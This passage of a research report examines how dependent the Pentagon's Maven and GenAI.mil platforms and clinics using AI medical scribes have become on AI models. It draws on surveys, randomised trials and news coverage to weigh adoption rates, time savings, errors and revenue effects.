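People review the output at two points, when an analyst checks a label and when an officer approves a strike. The second check can become very brief. In *Special Report*, Palantir representatives told Rozouvan that parts of the software can be automated to the point where a human operator only approves the target and the system links the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. This approval protects against error only if the soldier has the time and information to disagree.

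The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which should help units get this right, had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to a GAO audit covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, when Claude was becoming established in classified work. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration might have eased problems they had during that gap.

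### How much of Maven's speed comes from the language model?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Claude does not deserve credit for most of that increase. The best-documented gain comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those exercises took place largely or entirely before Claude was added, so the gain must have come mainly from computer vision and from having all the data in one place.

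An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* estimated that the language models increased targeting speed a further fivefold. One unnamed person's estimate is thin evidence, but it helps distinguish losing the language model from losing Maven altogether. Without the language model or a substitute, the Pentagon would keep the map, the detections and the strike tools but lose the summaries and pattern-finding. Losing Maven would be much worse, because the Pentagon couldn't quickly expand a team of 20 to 2,000.

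The Pentagon has also been retiring alternatives to Maven. Stanley said at the conference Defense One covered that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and he wants to extend it to logistics and budgeting. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own place in the budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every combatant command, the regional or specialised headquarters that direct US operations, already used it. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, but that estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

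CSIS lists NATO allies among the users, and the BBC's sources said that some allies share intelligence with Washington through the platform. Stanley said his office was also working with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and with a few NATO and Asian allies, to understand what they need. If the language model changed, allies whose staff had built their own assistants on it would have to test them again, while allies that only look at a shared map would hardly notice.

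### Why prompts tie a platform to one model

Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning that it works with models from different companies. Its commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but the choice on classified networks was much narrower. Even with a full catalogue, what people build on one model doesn't transfer cleanly to another.

A prompt is a set of instructions that somebody has adjusted until a particular model gives usable answers. In an automated workflow, the answers may go straight to another program before anyone reads them, so small differences between models matter. For example, a workflow might read 500 intercepted messages a day, rate each one as high, medium or low priority, and pass only the "high" ones to an analyst. If the old model passes on 25, a new model that interprets the messages equally well but tends to rate them higher might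 pass on 100, which is more than the analyst can read. A model that tends to rate them lower might pass on five, and nobody would see the messages that no longer got through.

Nothing crashes in either case, so engineers have to retest each workflow to find the fault. One contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The contractor preferred Claude, so this isn't a neutral test. Such inconsistency would do more damage in an automated chain than in a chat, where a person can ask again.

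Replacing a model is probably hardest where users have built their own tools with it. Palantir can list and test the workflows its own engineers wrote for Maven, some of them with Anthropic's coding tool, but it may know much less about the tools individual analysts have built. Pentagon developers complained to Reuters that changing models would mean losing the agents they had built to sift large amounts of data.

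### GenAI.mil and its two million users

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for wide use on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its only model, and cleared it for sensitive but unclassified information, according to War Department (2025), a release that uses the administration's new name for the department. Google said the platform would serve three million people. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers, and one senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether hackers had sent it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered everyone to log in and work the tool into their routines immediately.

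ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini in the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to offer Claude, but the dispute ended that plan.

GenAI.mil gained users quickly. The War Department counted one million in the first two months (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The total was still 1.7 million at the end of August, out of a workforce of three million (Fortune, 2026). In late September, Graham (2026) reported more than two million users in a single week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Since a weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, either at least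 300,000 people joined within about three weeks of ChatGPT and Grok being added, or officials changed how they counted.

Stanley said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* that perhaps 80,000 people across the department used AI before the launch. That would mean a 25-fold increase in nine months. Some of the increase was existing use moving to an official platform, since service members told DefenseScoop that colleagues had already been using public chatbots to write emails and performance reviews.

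Several published figures overstate use. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million" people, when the department was counting one million users. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. The number of prompts makes that hard to believe. By late May, 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 each in five and a half months, or roughly two a week. At one prompt a day, 1.5 million people would have sent 57 million in 38 days.

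The number of "power users" is a better guide to depth of use. In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) put it at about half a million, which is about a quarter of weekly users and a sixth of the workforce. That share of the workforce is not far from the one in five public-sector workers who told Gallup they used AI frequently.

### What the platform can and cannot do

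Early users mostly wrote awards packages, memos and standard operating procedures. Some complained that they had received no training. One defence official said that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which the military was shutting down. By September 2026 the complaints were about connections to other software. An official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no programming interface and no agents, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems.

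The remark about agents seems to conflict with the department's own numbers. Google added a tool for building agents without code in March (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*), and a senior official claimed in April that staff had created 100,000 agents (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*). This is probably because the word "agent" covers very different things. Google's examples draft meeting notes or break a project into a checklist. An agent that works across several systems is much harder to build, because without a programming interface other software can't call on the platform. Many of the 100,000 may also be practice attempts that nobody opened again.

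A Pentagon task force builds AI tools with military units, using GenAI.mil, Maven and the department's data platform. Its leader said in November 2026 that one agent, made with the 101st Airborne Division, had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The figure comes from the task force itself. If it is accurate, a unit that had planned its staffing around the agent would need 85 more hours each time it did the task without it.

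Staff cuts can have a similar effect even where the tool remains a simple chatbot. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told DefenseScoop that the department had lost "really, really good people" through its resignation scheme. He told one depleted team to use GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress. By his account, they came back about a week later and called it their best report in five years. The team could have managed without the chatbot before the cuts but might now struggle to do so.

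For most people on GenAI.mil, though, losing one supplier would be a small problem. If the Pentagon dropped Gemini, its users could switch to ChatGPT or Grok on the same platform, though they would lose some saved chats and agents. Maven had perhaps one twenty-fifth as many users, but they had no second model to use when the order to remove Claude came.

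## How fast have clinics taken up AI scribes?

In 2025, about 73% of US hospitals used an ambient scribe somewhere, but in early 2026 only about three in ten US doctors used AI to help write their notes. Cleveland Clinic got most of its outpatient clinicians to try a scribe within months, while a Texas group that left the choice to its clinicians had reached 28%. Family doctors in Britain started later, with 14% using scribes in August 2025.

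AI scribes fall somewhere between GenAI.mil and Maven in how hard they would be to do without. A scribe only writes notes, which every doctor has learned to do themselves. But it may do so at most of a doctor's appointments, and the notes become part of the patient's permanent record.

### From the conversation to the signed note

The doctor begins by asking the patient for permission to record. Patients at VA clinics agree verbally and can opt out at any time, even during a visit. Practice is looser in Britain. *Ambient AI in primary care*, an online survey of 1,003 GPs (family doctors), found that only 63% of the 141 who used scribes routinely asked for consent. Few patients refused when asked.

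The doctor then starts recording. Staff at Barts Health, a group of London hospitals, put a phone near the patient and an app records the conversation, according to Computer Weekly's *Oracle readies AI note-taker for NHS*. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript, and many products also label who said what. This step can introduce errors, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that results may vary with accents, regional dialects and speech impairments, and for people who speak English as a second language.

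Next, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, usually following a template. Some products copy passages from the transcript, while others combine information and write new sentences. The draft can be wrong even if the transcript is perfect. Suppose a patient says she stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets in March because they made her dizzy. The draft might list the tablets among her current medicines and leave out the dizziness. It would still read naturally, and a doctor in a hurry could easily miss the mistake. Many scribes also draft referral letters and suggest clinical codes, which gives the doctor more to check.

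The doctor corrects the draft, signs it and files it in the EHR. If the scribe connects directly to the EHR, the text goes into the right chart. Otherwise the doctor has to copy and paste it, and may paste it into the wrong patient's record. NHS England calls integration with the EHR essential, partly for this reason.

The clinician who signs the note is responsible for it. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2026), restated this in July when it confirmed that tools that only transcribe and summarise are not medical devices. NHS England warns that health organisations may also be liable for claims arising from a scribe's mistakes, and advises them to write the supplier's share of responsibility into the contract.

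Among the 141 British users, 32% reported errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Errors were most common in consultations with several people, in complex histories and in conversations that were not in English. The survey could count only the errors that GPs noticed. An error that a doctor signs without noticing stays in the record, and the data needed to check it may soon be deleted. According to Eilers, in *Ambient AI Scribe Gives Veterans More Face Time, Less Screen Time*, VA deletes the captured data after 30 days, so nobody there can later compare a doubtful note with what the patient said.

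Careful checking also takes up some of the time a scribe saves. This may be one reason why a study of five academic medical centres, summarised in the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), found modest savings.

### Three in four hospitals, three in ten doctors

The best estimate for US hospitals comes from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). It is based on a national survey run from April to October 2025, with responses from 2,203 hospitals weighted to represent all non-federal hospitals in the country. About 73% used AI for ambient documentation, the most common use of AI. According to the paper, generative AI has spread through hospitals even faster than EHRs did between 2011 and 2014, when hospitals received large federal payments for adopting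 them.

The share of US hospitals using generative AI integrated with their electronic health records (EHRs) nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 2024 figure comes from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used some generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 rate covers only AI integrated with the EHR.

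A hospital counts as a user in these surveys even if only one department has a scribe. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) does not rely on hospitals' own reports, but its measure is just as generous. It found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic, the country's largest EHR supplier, belonged to health systems that had installed a scribe from Epic's marketplace, or were installing one, by June 2025. If a system of ten hospitals was testing a scribe at one of them, all ten counted.

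Adoption also varied with hospital ownership. After adjusting for size, finances and other differences, Yang and Graetz estimated adoption at 70% among non-profit hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones.

Surveys of doctors give a lower figure. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors in January and February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about their own practice, 72% used at least one AI tool, up from 38% in 2023. The more widely quoted figure of 81% includes the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, so it isn't comparable with the 38% from 2023.

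Far fewer of the doctors used AI for paperwork. About 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, and 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20%. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some doctors twice. Neither category matches ambient scribes exactly, since a doctor who types a few points into a chatbot and asks for a progress note would also count.

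In a January 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors that also offers AI tools, 29% of doctors used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes, according to eMarketer's *63% of doctors use AI, but adoption drops with age*. The respondents are not a representative sample, but the result is close to the medical association's figure, which makes "about three in ten" more believable.

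Doximity's November 2026 survey found that more than half of doctors use AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*), up from 37% in its previous report, which combined two rounds of answers from 2025 and early 2026. Much of the new use is for medical literature searches and other help with clinical decisions, so the rise is weak evidence that scribes have spread as quickly.

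The hospital and doctor figures are compatible. A hospital with 500 doctors counts as using a scribe even if only 20 people are piloting one. In addition, many doctors work outside hospitals, and only about a quarter of the medical association's respondents gave a hospital as their practice setting.

### Trying a scribe and relying on one

Cleveland Clinic rolled out its AI scribe quickly. After comparing several products, it chose one from Ambience and began offering it to all outpatient clinicians in March 2025. Clinicians had to attend training before using it, and the contract set targets for how many clinicians to add in each wave. Ambience answered questions by live chat around the clock.

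*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 5,748 attended the training and 4,826 (79%) used the scribe at least once. Staff of Ambience, the scribe's vendor, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the company's account of its own success.

Having used a scribe once is a low bar, as the paper points out. A better measure is the share of eligible appointments at which a clinician uses it. Cleveland Clinic reports 70% after a year, but only among "established users", who had used the scribe at least 50 times, so the average leaves out clinicians who gave up early. The paper cites other research in which the median was 52.5%, with the middle half of clinicians ranging from 18% to 81%.

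So even committed users write many notes without the scribe, which should help them keep the skill if the simulations in *The enrichment paradox* are right. But doctors may write only the easy notes themselves. A doctor at Austin Regional Clinic in Texas told TechTarget that he tends to use the scribe for complex cases and other methods for simple ones.

Kaiser Permanente's rollout involved more clinicians than Cleveland Clinic's, but they probably used the scribes less often. *Beyond human ears* describes a large health system, apparently Kaiser's doctors' group in northern California, where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million appointments in 14 months, or roughly six a week each. Cleveland Clinic's clinicians recorded more than 3.5 million appointments in a little over a year, or about 14 a week each. Both averages include people who started late or soon stopped,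 so regular users must have recorded more.

Austin Regional Clinic took the opposite approach to Cleveland's. It told all of its roughly 450 clinicians that a scribe called Suki was available, let them try it for three months and required nobody to use it. About 126 were using it when the clinic's leaders spoke to TechTarget for *Why one clinic lets physicians choose when & how to use ambient AI*. The clinic reported that 97% of these users met Suki's benchmark for high engagement, which is about 122 people, or 27% of all its clinicians.

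Among the others, several surgeons found that Suki didn't suit their work, and some early users disliked the format or level of detail of its notes. A few came back after the company improved it. If Austin Regional Clinic had to switch Suki off now, nearly three-quarters of its clinicians would notice no change in their own work, and the rest would have colleagues who still write notes without it.

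Some staff at Rome Health, in upstate New York, still preferred dictating and typing two years into its rollout of AI scribes, its chief medical information officer said in TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes*. At a clinic in West Virginia, the people who at first most opposed a scribe called Heidi became its heaviest users, according to a manager there. Heidi's maker organised the panel, and both speakers sit on its customer board, so favourable stories were more likely to come up.

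### Veterans Affairs goes national in eight months

VA began piloting AI scribes in October 2025 and expanded the pilot to 10 medical centres before going national. By June 2026, it had made a scribe available to all its primary care doctors, physician assistants and advanced practice nurses. That is fast for a health service with 170 medical centres, but it doesn't show how many of those clinicians use the scribe.

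A VA system in the Ozarks started using an AI scribe in March 2026 and has published figures on its use. Eilers reports that 46 providers had created more than 22,600 notes with it, or about 490 each. The system has since expanded the scribe from primary care to some specialists.

VA also avoided relying on a single company. Knowtex (2026), which won a $15 million contract, reports that its scribe covers primary care at 79 VA medical centre locations. Abridge's scribe is available at more than 75 medical centres, according to TechTarget's *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization*. These are largely the companies' own figures. If the two lists don't overlap much, VA has in effect divided the country between the two companies. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Rise8, Thoughtworks Land VA Contract for AI Tech Rollout*, the contractors managing the expansion are also supposed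 to set up a secure process for adding more suppliers. If one scribe failed, VA would have another that already met its security requirements and worked with its records. The Pentagon had no such replacement when it ordered Claude out of Maven.

The case for expansion rested partly on small trials. Knowtex cites a VA evaluation in Kansas City in which all 18 clinicians wanted to keep the scribe after 90 days. This is evidence of the clinicians' preference, like the finding that civil servants wanted to keep Copilot.

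The military health system is at an earlier stage. It ran a six-week pilot at four facilities in late 2025 and introduced a scribe at Walter Reed, its best-known hospital, in February 2026, according to the Defense Health Agency's *AI Scribe technology for medical professionals reduces notetaking* (2026).

### England starts with guidance

NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025, before most GPs had tried one. In the survey that August, 14% of GPs used a scribe, 39% intended to adopt one soon and 46% had no plans to. The respondents volunteered through an online network for doctors, so the true shares may differ somewhat.

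Under the guidance, an NHS organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and assess the risks to patients' data before it introduces a scribe. A pilot may last up to four months and doesn't exempt the supplier from the rules. A hospital that changed supplier would probably have to repeat much of the safety and data assessment.

In January 2026, NHS England (2026) launched a national registry of 19 AI scribe suppliers to speed up adoption. The registry now lists 30. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete, so local organisations must still decide what to use and do their own assurance. The registry makes it easier to find a replacement scribe, but a hospital can't necessarily start using one the next day.

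By July 2026, the NHS was planning a national rollout, starting with hospital appointments that don't need an overnight stay. Four hospital trusts in south-west London planned to offer scribes to tens of thousands of staff, and trusts in Manchester and Liverpool were expanding theirs to more than 3,000 clinicians, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. These figures again count people who will have access.

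NHS England promotes AI scribes as a way to give doctors more time with patients. But in November 2026, Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, which describes an NHS support programme, still listed their impact on cost and safety as "not well understood".

English adoption is also concentrated in one company, despite a list of 30 suppliers. Among GPs who used scribes in August 2025, 86% used Heidi. In July 2026, NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its sole supplier (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*). Having one supplier makes training and monitoring simpler, and a large buyer can negotiate a better price. But if Heidi had a serious fault or went out of business, practices across the region would all need a replacement at the same time.

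### When the EHR company sells the scribe

Most scribes began as separate products from specialist companies, but the big EHR suppliers have since built scribes into their own systems. Oracle, which makes the EHR that VA is slowly installing, piloted its scribe at several English hospital groups, including Barts Health and Imperial College Healthcare. The groups decided to use it more widely even though it wasn't yet on the NHS registry. Oracle claims the scribe has hundreds of customers in the United States.

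EHR suppliers have an advantage because their scribes are already inside the software that doctors have open all day. Among hospitals that use generative AI, those on Epic were about 42 percentage points more likely than others to get it from their EHR supplier, according to Richwine and colleagues. That figure covers all generative AI, including tools that draft replies to patients' messages, which most hospitals got only from their EHR supplier.

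Scribes are easier for outside companies to offer because they write mainly from a recording and need less of the data held in the EHR. Yang and Graetz counted scribe installations at Epic hospitals in June 2025 and found that three outside products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) accounted for more than 80% of them. They included only products in Epic's marketplace for outside companies, so a scribe made by Epic itself would not have appeared. The marketplace also gives Epic some influence over companies it may compete with. Richwine and colleagues note concerns that EHR suppliers could restrict outside AI tools, and suggest that standard connections to patient records would give hospitals more choice.

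A hospital can keep an outside scribe when it changes its EHR. VA has been replacing its old records system since 2018 and had moved only 17 medical centres to the new one by the time Abridge's scribe arrived. Abridge works in both systems, so doctors don't have to learn a new way of writing notes when their clinic changes over. A scribe built into the EHR is simpler to install and needs no separate connection, but a hospital that leaves the EHR supplier loses the scribe as well. The hospital may also find it hard to justify paying for a second scribe if the first comes with software it already has.

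Replacing one scribe with another seems manageable. When Cleveland Clinic chose Ambience, 188 eligible clinicians had been testing other companies' scribes. The clinic moved them first to keep the interruption short. Of these clinicians, 186 attended the training and 165 went on to use Ambience. Rome Health also switched from another scribe to Heidi, and its chief medical information officer reported that adoption improved because doctors could give Heidi more detailed instructions.

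That flexibility may make the next switch harder. Doctors at Rome Health can shape how Heidi writes, and their information officer often writes the instructions for those who are slow to start. At Cleveland Clinic, requests for custom physical-exam templates were among the most common reasons for contacting support. As with the prompts in Maven, each doctor, or someone helping them, would have to adjust those instructions again for a new scribe. Some scribes now do more than write notes. VA's version of Abridge can prepare doctors before a visit, suggest topics to discuss and recommend orders afterwards. A clinic that comes to depend on those functions will need a replacement that does all of them.

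## What would clinicians and patients lose if AI scribes were withdrawn?

A doctor who lost an AI scribe would probably spend 7 to 22 more minutes a day on notes, judging by two randomised trials published in NEJM AI in late 2025. Heavy users would lose more time, and many would be more exhausted. Hospitals would lose some billing revenue, though on average probably less than they pay for the software. All these figures come from studies of clinicians who gained a scribe, so they are a good guide to losing one only if clinicians can still work as they did before.

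### What two randomised trials measured

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or carry on as before. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the doctors who had no scribe (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users cut theirs by 1.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds a note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX.

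These averages are small partly because doctors used the scribes at only about three visits in ten. If the 23 seconds is an average over all their notes, and the whole saving came from notes that Nabla drafted, Nabla saved about 78 seconds on each one. The group as a whole would then lose very little if Nabla were switched off, and most of the loss would fall on the doctors who used it often.

In questionnaires, the UCLA doctors with a scribe also scored nearly three points better on a 10-to-50 scale of burnout and working conditions, and their work exhaustion fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The exhaustion result for Nabla was not statistically significant. Lukac and colleagues treat these as secondary findings that larger trials need to confirm. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which may have affected their answers. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce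 documentation time* also cautions that the trial was short and took place at a single academic centre.

The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller, but its clinicians used the scribe much more. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to receive Abridge's scribe in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. The waves were six weeks apart in a 24-week trial, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*. The university's hospital system and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the trial, and Abridge gave no money.

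Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Removing a few extreme values barely changed that figure. But when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction in work outside normal hours was about 11 minutes a day and no longer statistically significant.

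The share of clinicians with a high work exhaustion score also fell, from 56% at the start of the trial to 35% at the end. Some of that fall may have had nothing to do with the scribe, because this is a before-and-after comparison, but the trial's randomised analysis also found less exhaustion. Professional fulfilment rose a little, though not significantly.

The two trials' results probably differ mainly because of how much people used the scribes. Participants at Wisconsin typically used them for 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA. The Wisconsin trial also required participants to be willing to use the scribe and to see at least 20 patients a week, which excluded many of the people least likely to benefit. Karandeep Singh, a health AI officer at UC San Diego who co-wrote an article on both trials, put the time savings across the three products at 7 to 22 minutes a day in a post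 republished by OncoDaily. He warned that some of these figures may be too high because they rely on activity logs from Epic's EHR.

### Why some studies report much larger savings

Scribes appear to save the most time in studies without a comparison group. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that a scribe cut documentation time by 69% in simulated primary care visits. One study of 45 clinicians, cited in *Beyond human ears*, found that scribes saved 2.6 minutes per appointment, nearly seven times the figure for Nabla at UCLA. Simulations leave out the inbox messages and test results that fill a real clinic day, and small pilots tend to attract clinicians who are already enthusiastic about the tool.

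Clinicians also overestimate the time they save. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at one medical group where most clinicians said they saved hours a week, but EHR logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour a week. That average covered only heavy users, so the average across the whole pilot was probably lower.

Burnout results also vary. The same pilot found no significant change, but among 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, according to *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*. Novelty could account for some of the drop over such a short period.

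The best observational evidence agrees fairly well with the trials. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received access to a scribe. It compared the change in each adopter's working time with the change among colleagues over the same months, which removes trends that affected everyone. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, a 10% reduction. Their total time in the EHR fell by only 13 minutes, perhaps because they spent some of the saved time on other EHR tasks, such as checking notes or answering patients' messages.

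Time in the EHR outside working hours fell by three minutes, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The fall was significant in some alternative analyses, so a small reduction in after-hours work is possible.

At four of the five health systems, clinicians had chosen to use the scribe. Volunteers may benefit more than their colleagues, so their results may overstate the benefit of giving scribes to everybody at a hospital. This matters less for estimating the effect of withdrawal, because volunteers are the people who would lose the tool. Heavy users, who used the scribe for at least half their visits, saved about 27 minutes of documentation time, compared with about 10 minutes for the rest. Rotenstein and colleagues classed 32% of adopters as heavy users, but the health systems had no usage data for a quarter of adopters. Heavy users made up 43% of those with data.

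The estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption. Clinicians may later save more time as they learn to use the scribe, or less as they check it more carefully. Afshar and Baumann also note that a supplier can update a scribe without telling the hospital, so the product may behave differently in week 15 than in week 2. Their team now tests for sudden changes in note times and usage on a rolling two-week basis. A hospital that does the same would have a current estimate of what it would lose by withdrawing the scribe.

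Pooling the studies doesn't settle how much AI scribes reduce documentation work. One meta-analysis, cited in *Beyond Time Saved*, combined 14 studies and found a moderate fall in documentation workload, but the studies varied widely and were mostly of low quality. Another, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found a smaller effect on documentation time, with a range wide enough to include zero. The two analyses measured somewhat different things, and scribes may do more to reduce how heavy the work feels than how long it takes.

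### What clinicians and patients would notice

The minutes saved seem too few to explain how much better clinicians say they feel, as Rebecca Mishuris, the senior researcher on the five-centre study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. One possible explanation is that a doctor with a scribe no longer has to listen, think and type at the same time. Clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain. If this explanation is right, counting only the lost minutes would leave out much of what clinicians would lose.

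Nearly all the Wisconsin interviewees said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the hospital removed the software. But the group was only ten people who used the scribe at most of their visits, and people who talk about leaving often stay. Still, losing even one or two doctors could hurt a clinic more than the extra typing for those who remain, because a new doctor takes months to recruit.

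Patients might find clinicians less attentive without AI scribes. Researchers at Wisconsin interviewed 20 patients, who said clinicians using the scribes were more attentive and open to discussion, and that the notes were easier to understand. The researchers had invited 856 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. During the trial, 22 patients declined to be recorded, fewer than one in a thousand.

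Withdrawing the scribes would also remove the mistakes they make. UCLA doctors noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. At Wisconsin, a language model graded nearly 8,000 notes, which averaged about 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.0 for how well they brought information together. One language model may miss errors that another tends to make, so these grades need human checks. Notes that doctors write unaided also have gaps. Professional coders at Wisconsin compared notes with the billed diagnoses and gave the scribe's notes 6.9 out of 10 and human-written notes 5.9.

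Lost appointments would be the most direct harm, but so far it looks small. Adopters in the five-centre study saw about half an extra patient a week, and none of the health systems required them to see more. In comments collected for *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, one clinician wrote that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients". A clinic that had shortened its appointments because of the scribe could lose more. If 50 clinicians had each added one visit a day, the clinic would have to fit in 250 visits a week some other way.

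### What a hospital would lose in revenue

On average, a scribe brings in less extra revenue than it costs. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated the gain at $167 a month per clinician, based on what Medicare pays for office visits. Scribes cost $300 to $500 per user a month, according to an interview published by NIHCM, a health policy foundation. A clinic with 100 users would save about $13,000 to $33,000 a month by switching the scribe off, not counting the value of clinicians' time.

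An AI scribe would save a clinician with 20 full clinic days a month a little over five hours a month, so it would pay for itself if an hour of the clinician's time were worth roughly $25 to $63. Doctors cost more than that, so the scribe is worth keeping for those who see patients full time and use it regularly. The case is weaker for a doctor with one clinic a week. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), puts the time saved at about two hours per physician a year. That looks like an error, since even seven minutes a day adds up to over 20 hours in a year of 200 clinic days.

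The University of California, San Francisco, one of the five health systems, has published its own results. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) found in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* that doctors with access to a scribe billed more per visit and saw 0.8 more patients a week. They estimated the gain at $3,044 a year per doctor, less than the subscription price. Insurers did not refuse more of these doctors' claims than before. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra billing came from more care, more accurate records or exaggeration.

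Suppliers promise much more. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, quote one that advertises an extra $13,000 per clinician a year. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, say the industry's sales pitch has moved from saving doctors' time to raising revenue. They cite Riverside Health in Virginia, which reported 11% more billable work by its doctors and 14% more recorded diagnoses of the kind that raise insurance payments, though these figures come from the scribe's maker.

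The money comes largely from how Americans pay for care. Doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels according to its complexity, and the note has to justify the level. A scribe's note that includes everything the patient mentioned can support a higher level than a few hurried lines can. Billing one level higher might bring in $10 to $40 more, according to HLTH (2026). In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers run the Medicare benefits, the government pays a plan more for members with more recorded illnesses. Doctors get a share of that money only if their contract with the plan allows it.

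Hospital managers may care more about this billing revenue than about the time saved, because only the revenue appears in the accounts, where they would also see its loss. The saved time goes to the doctor, who might use it to go home earlier or answer messages.

### The dispute with insurers

Trilliant Health, a market research company, studied six large health systems that had publicly announced they were using scribes. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* reports that all six moved towards billing office visits at higher levels between 2018 and 2024. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* reports that the share of high-level visits rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for existing ones. Trilliant thinks better documentation is a likelier cause than fraud. A rule change in 2021 also made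 it easier to justify higher levels, so some of the increase would probably have happened without AI.

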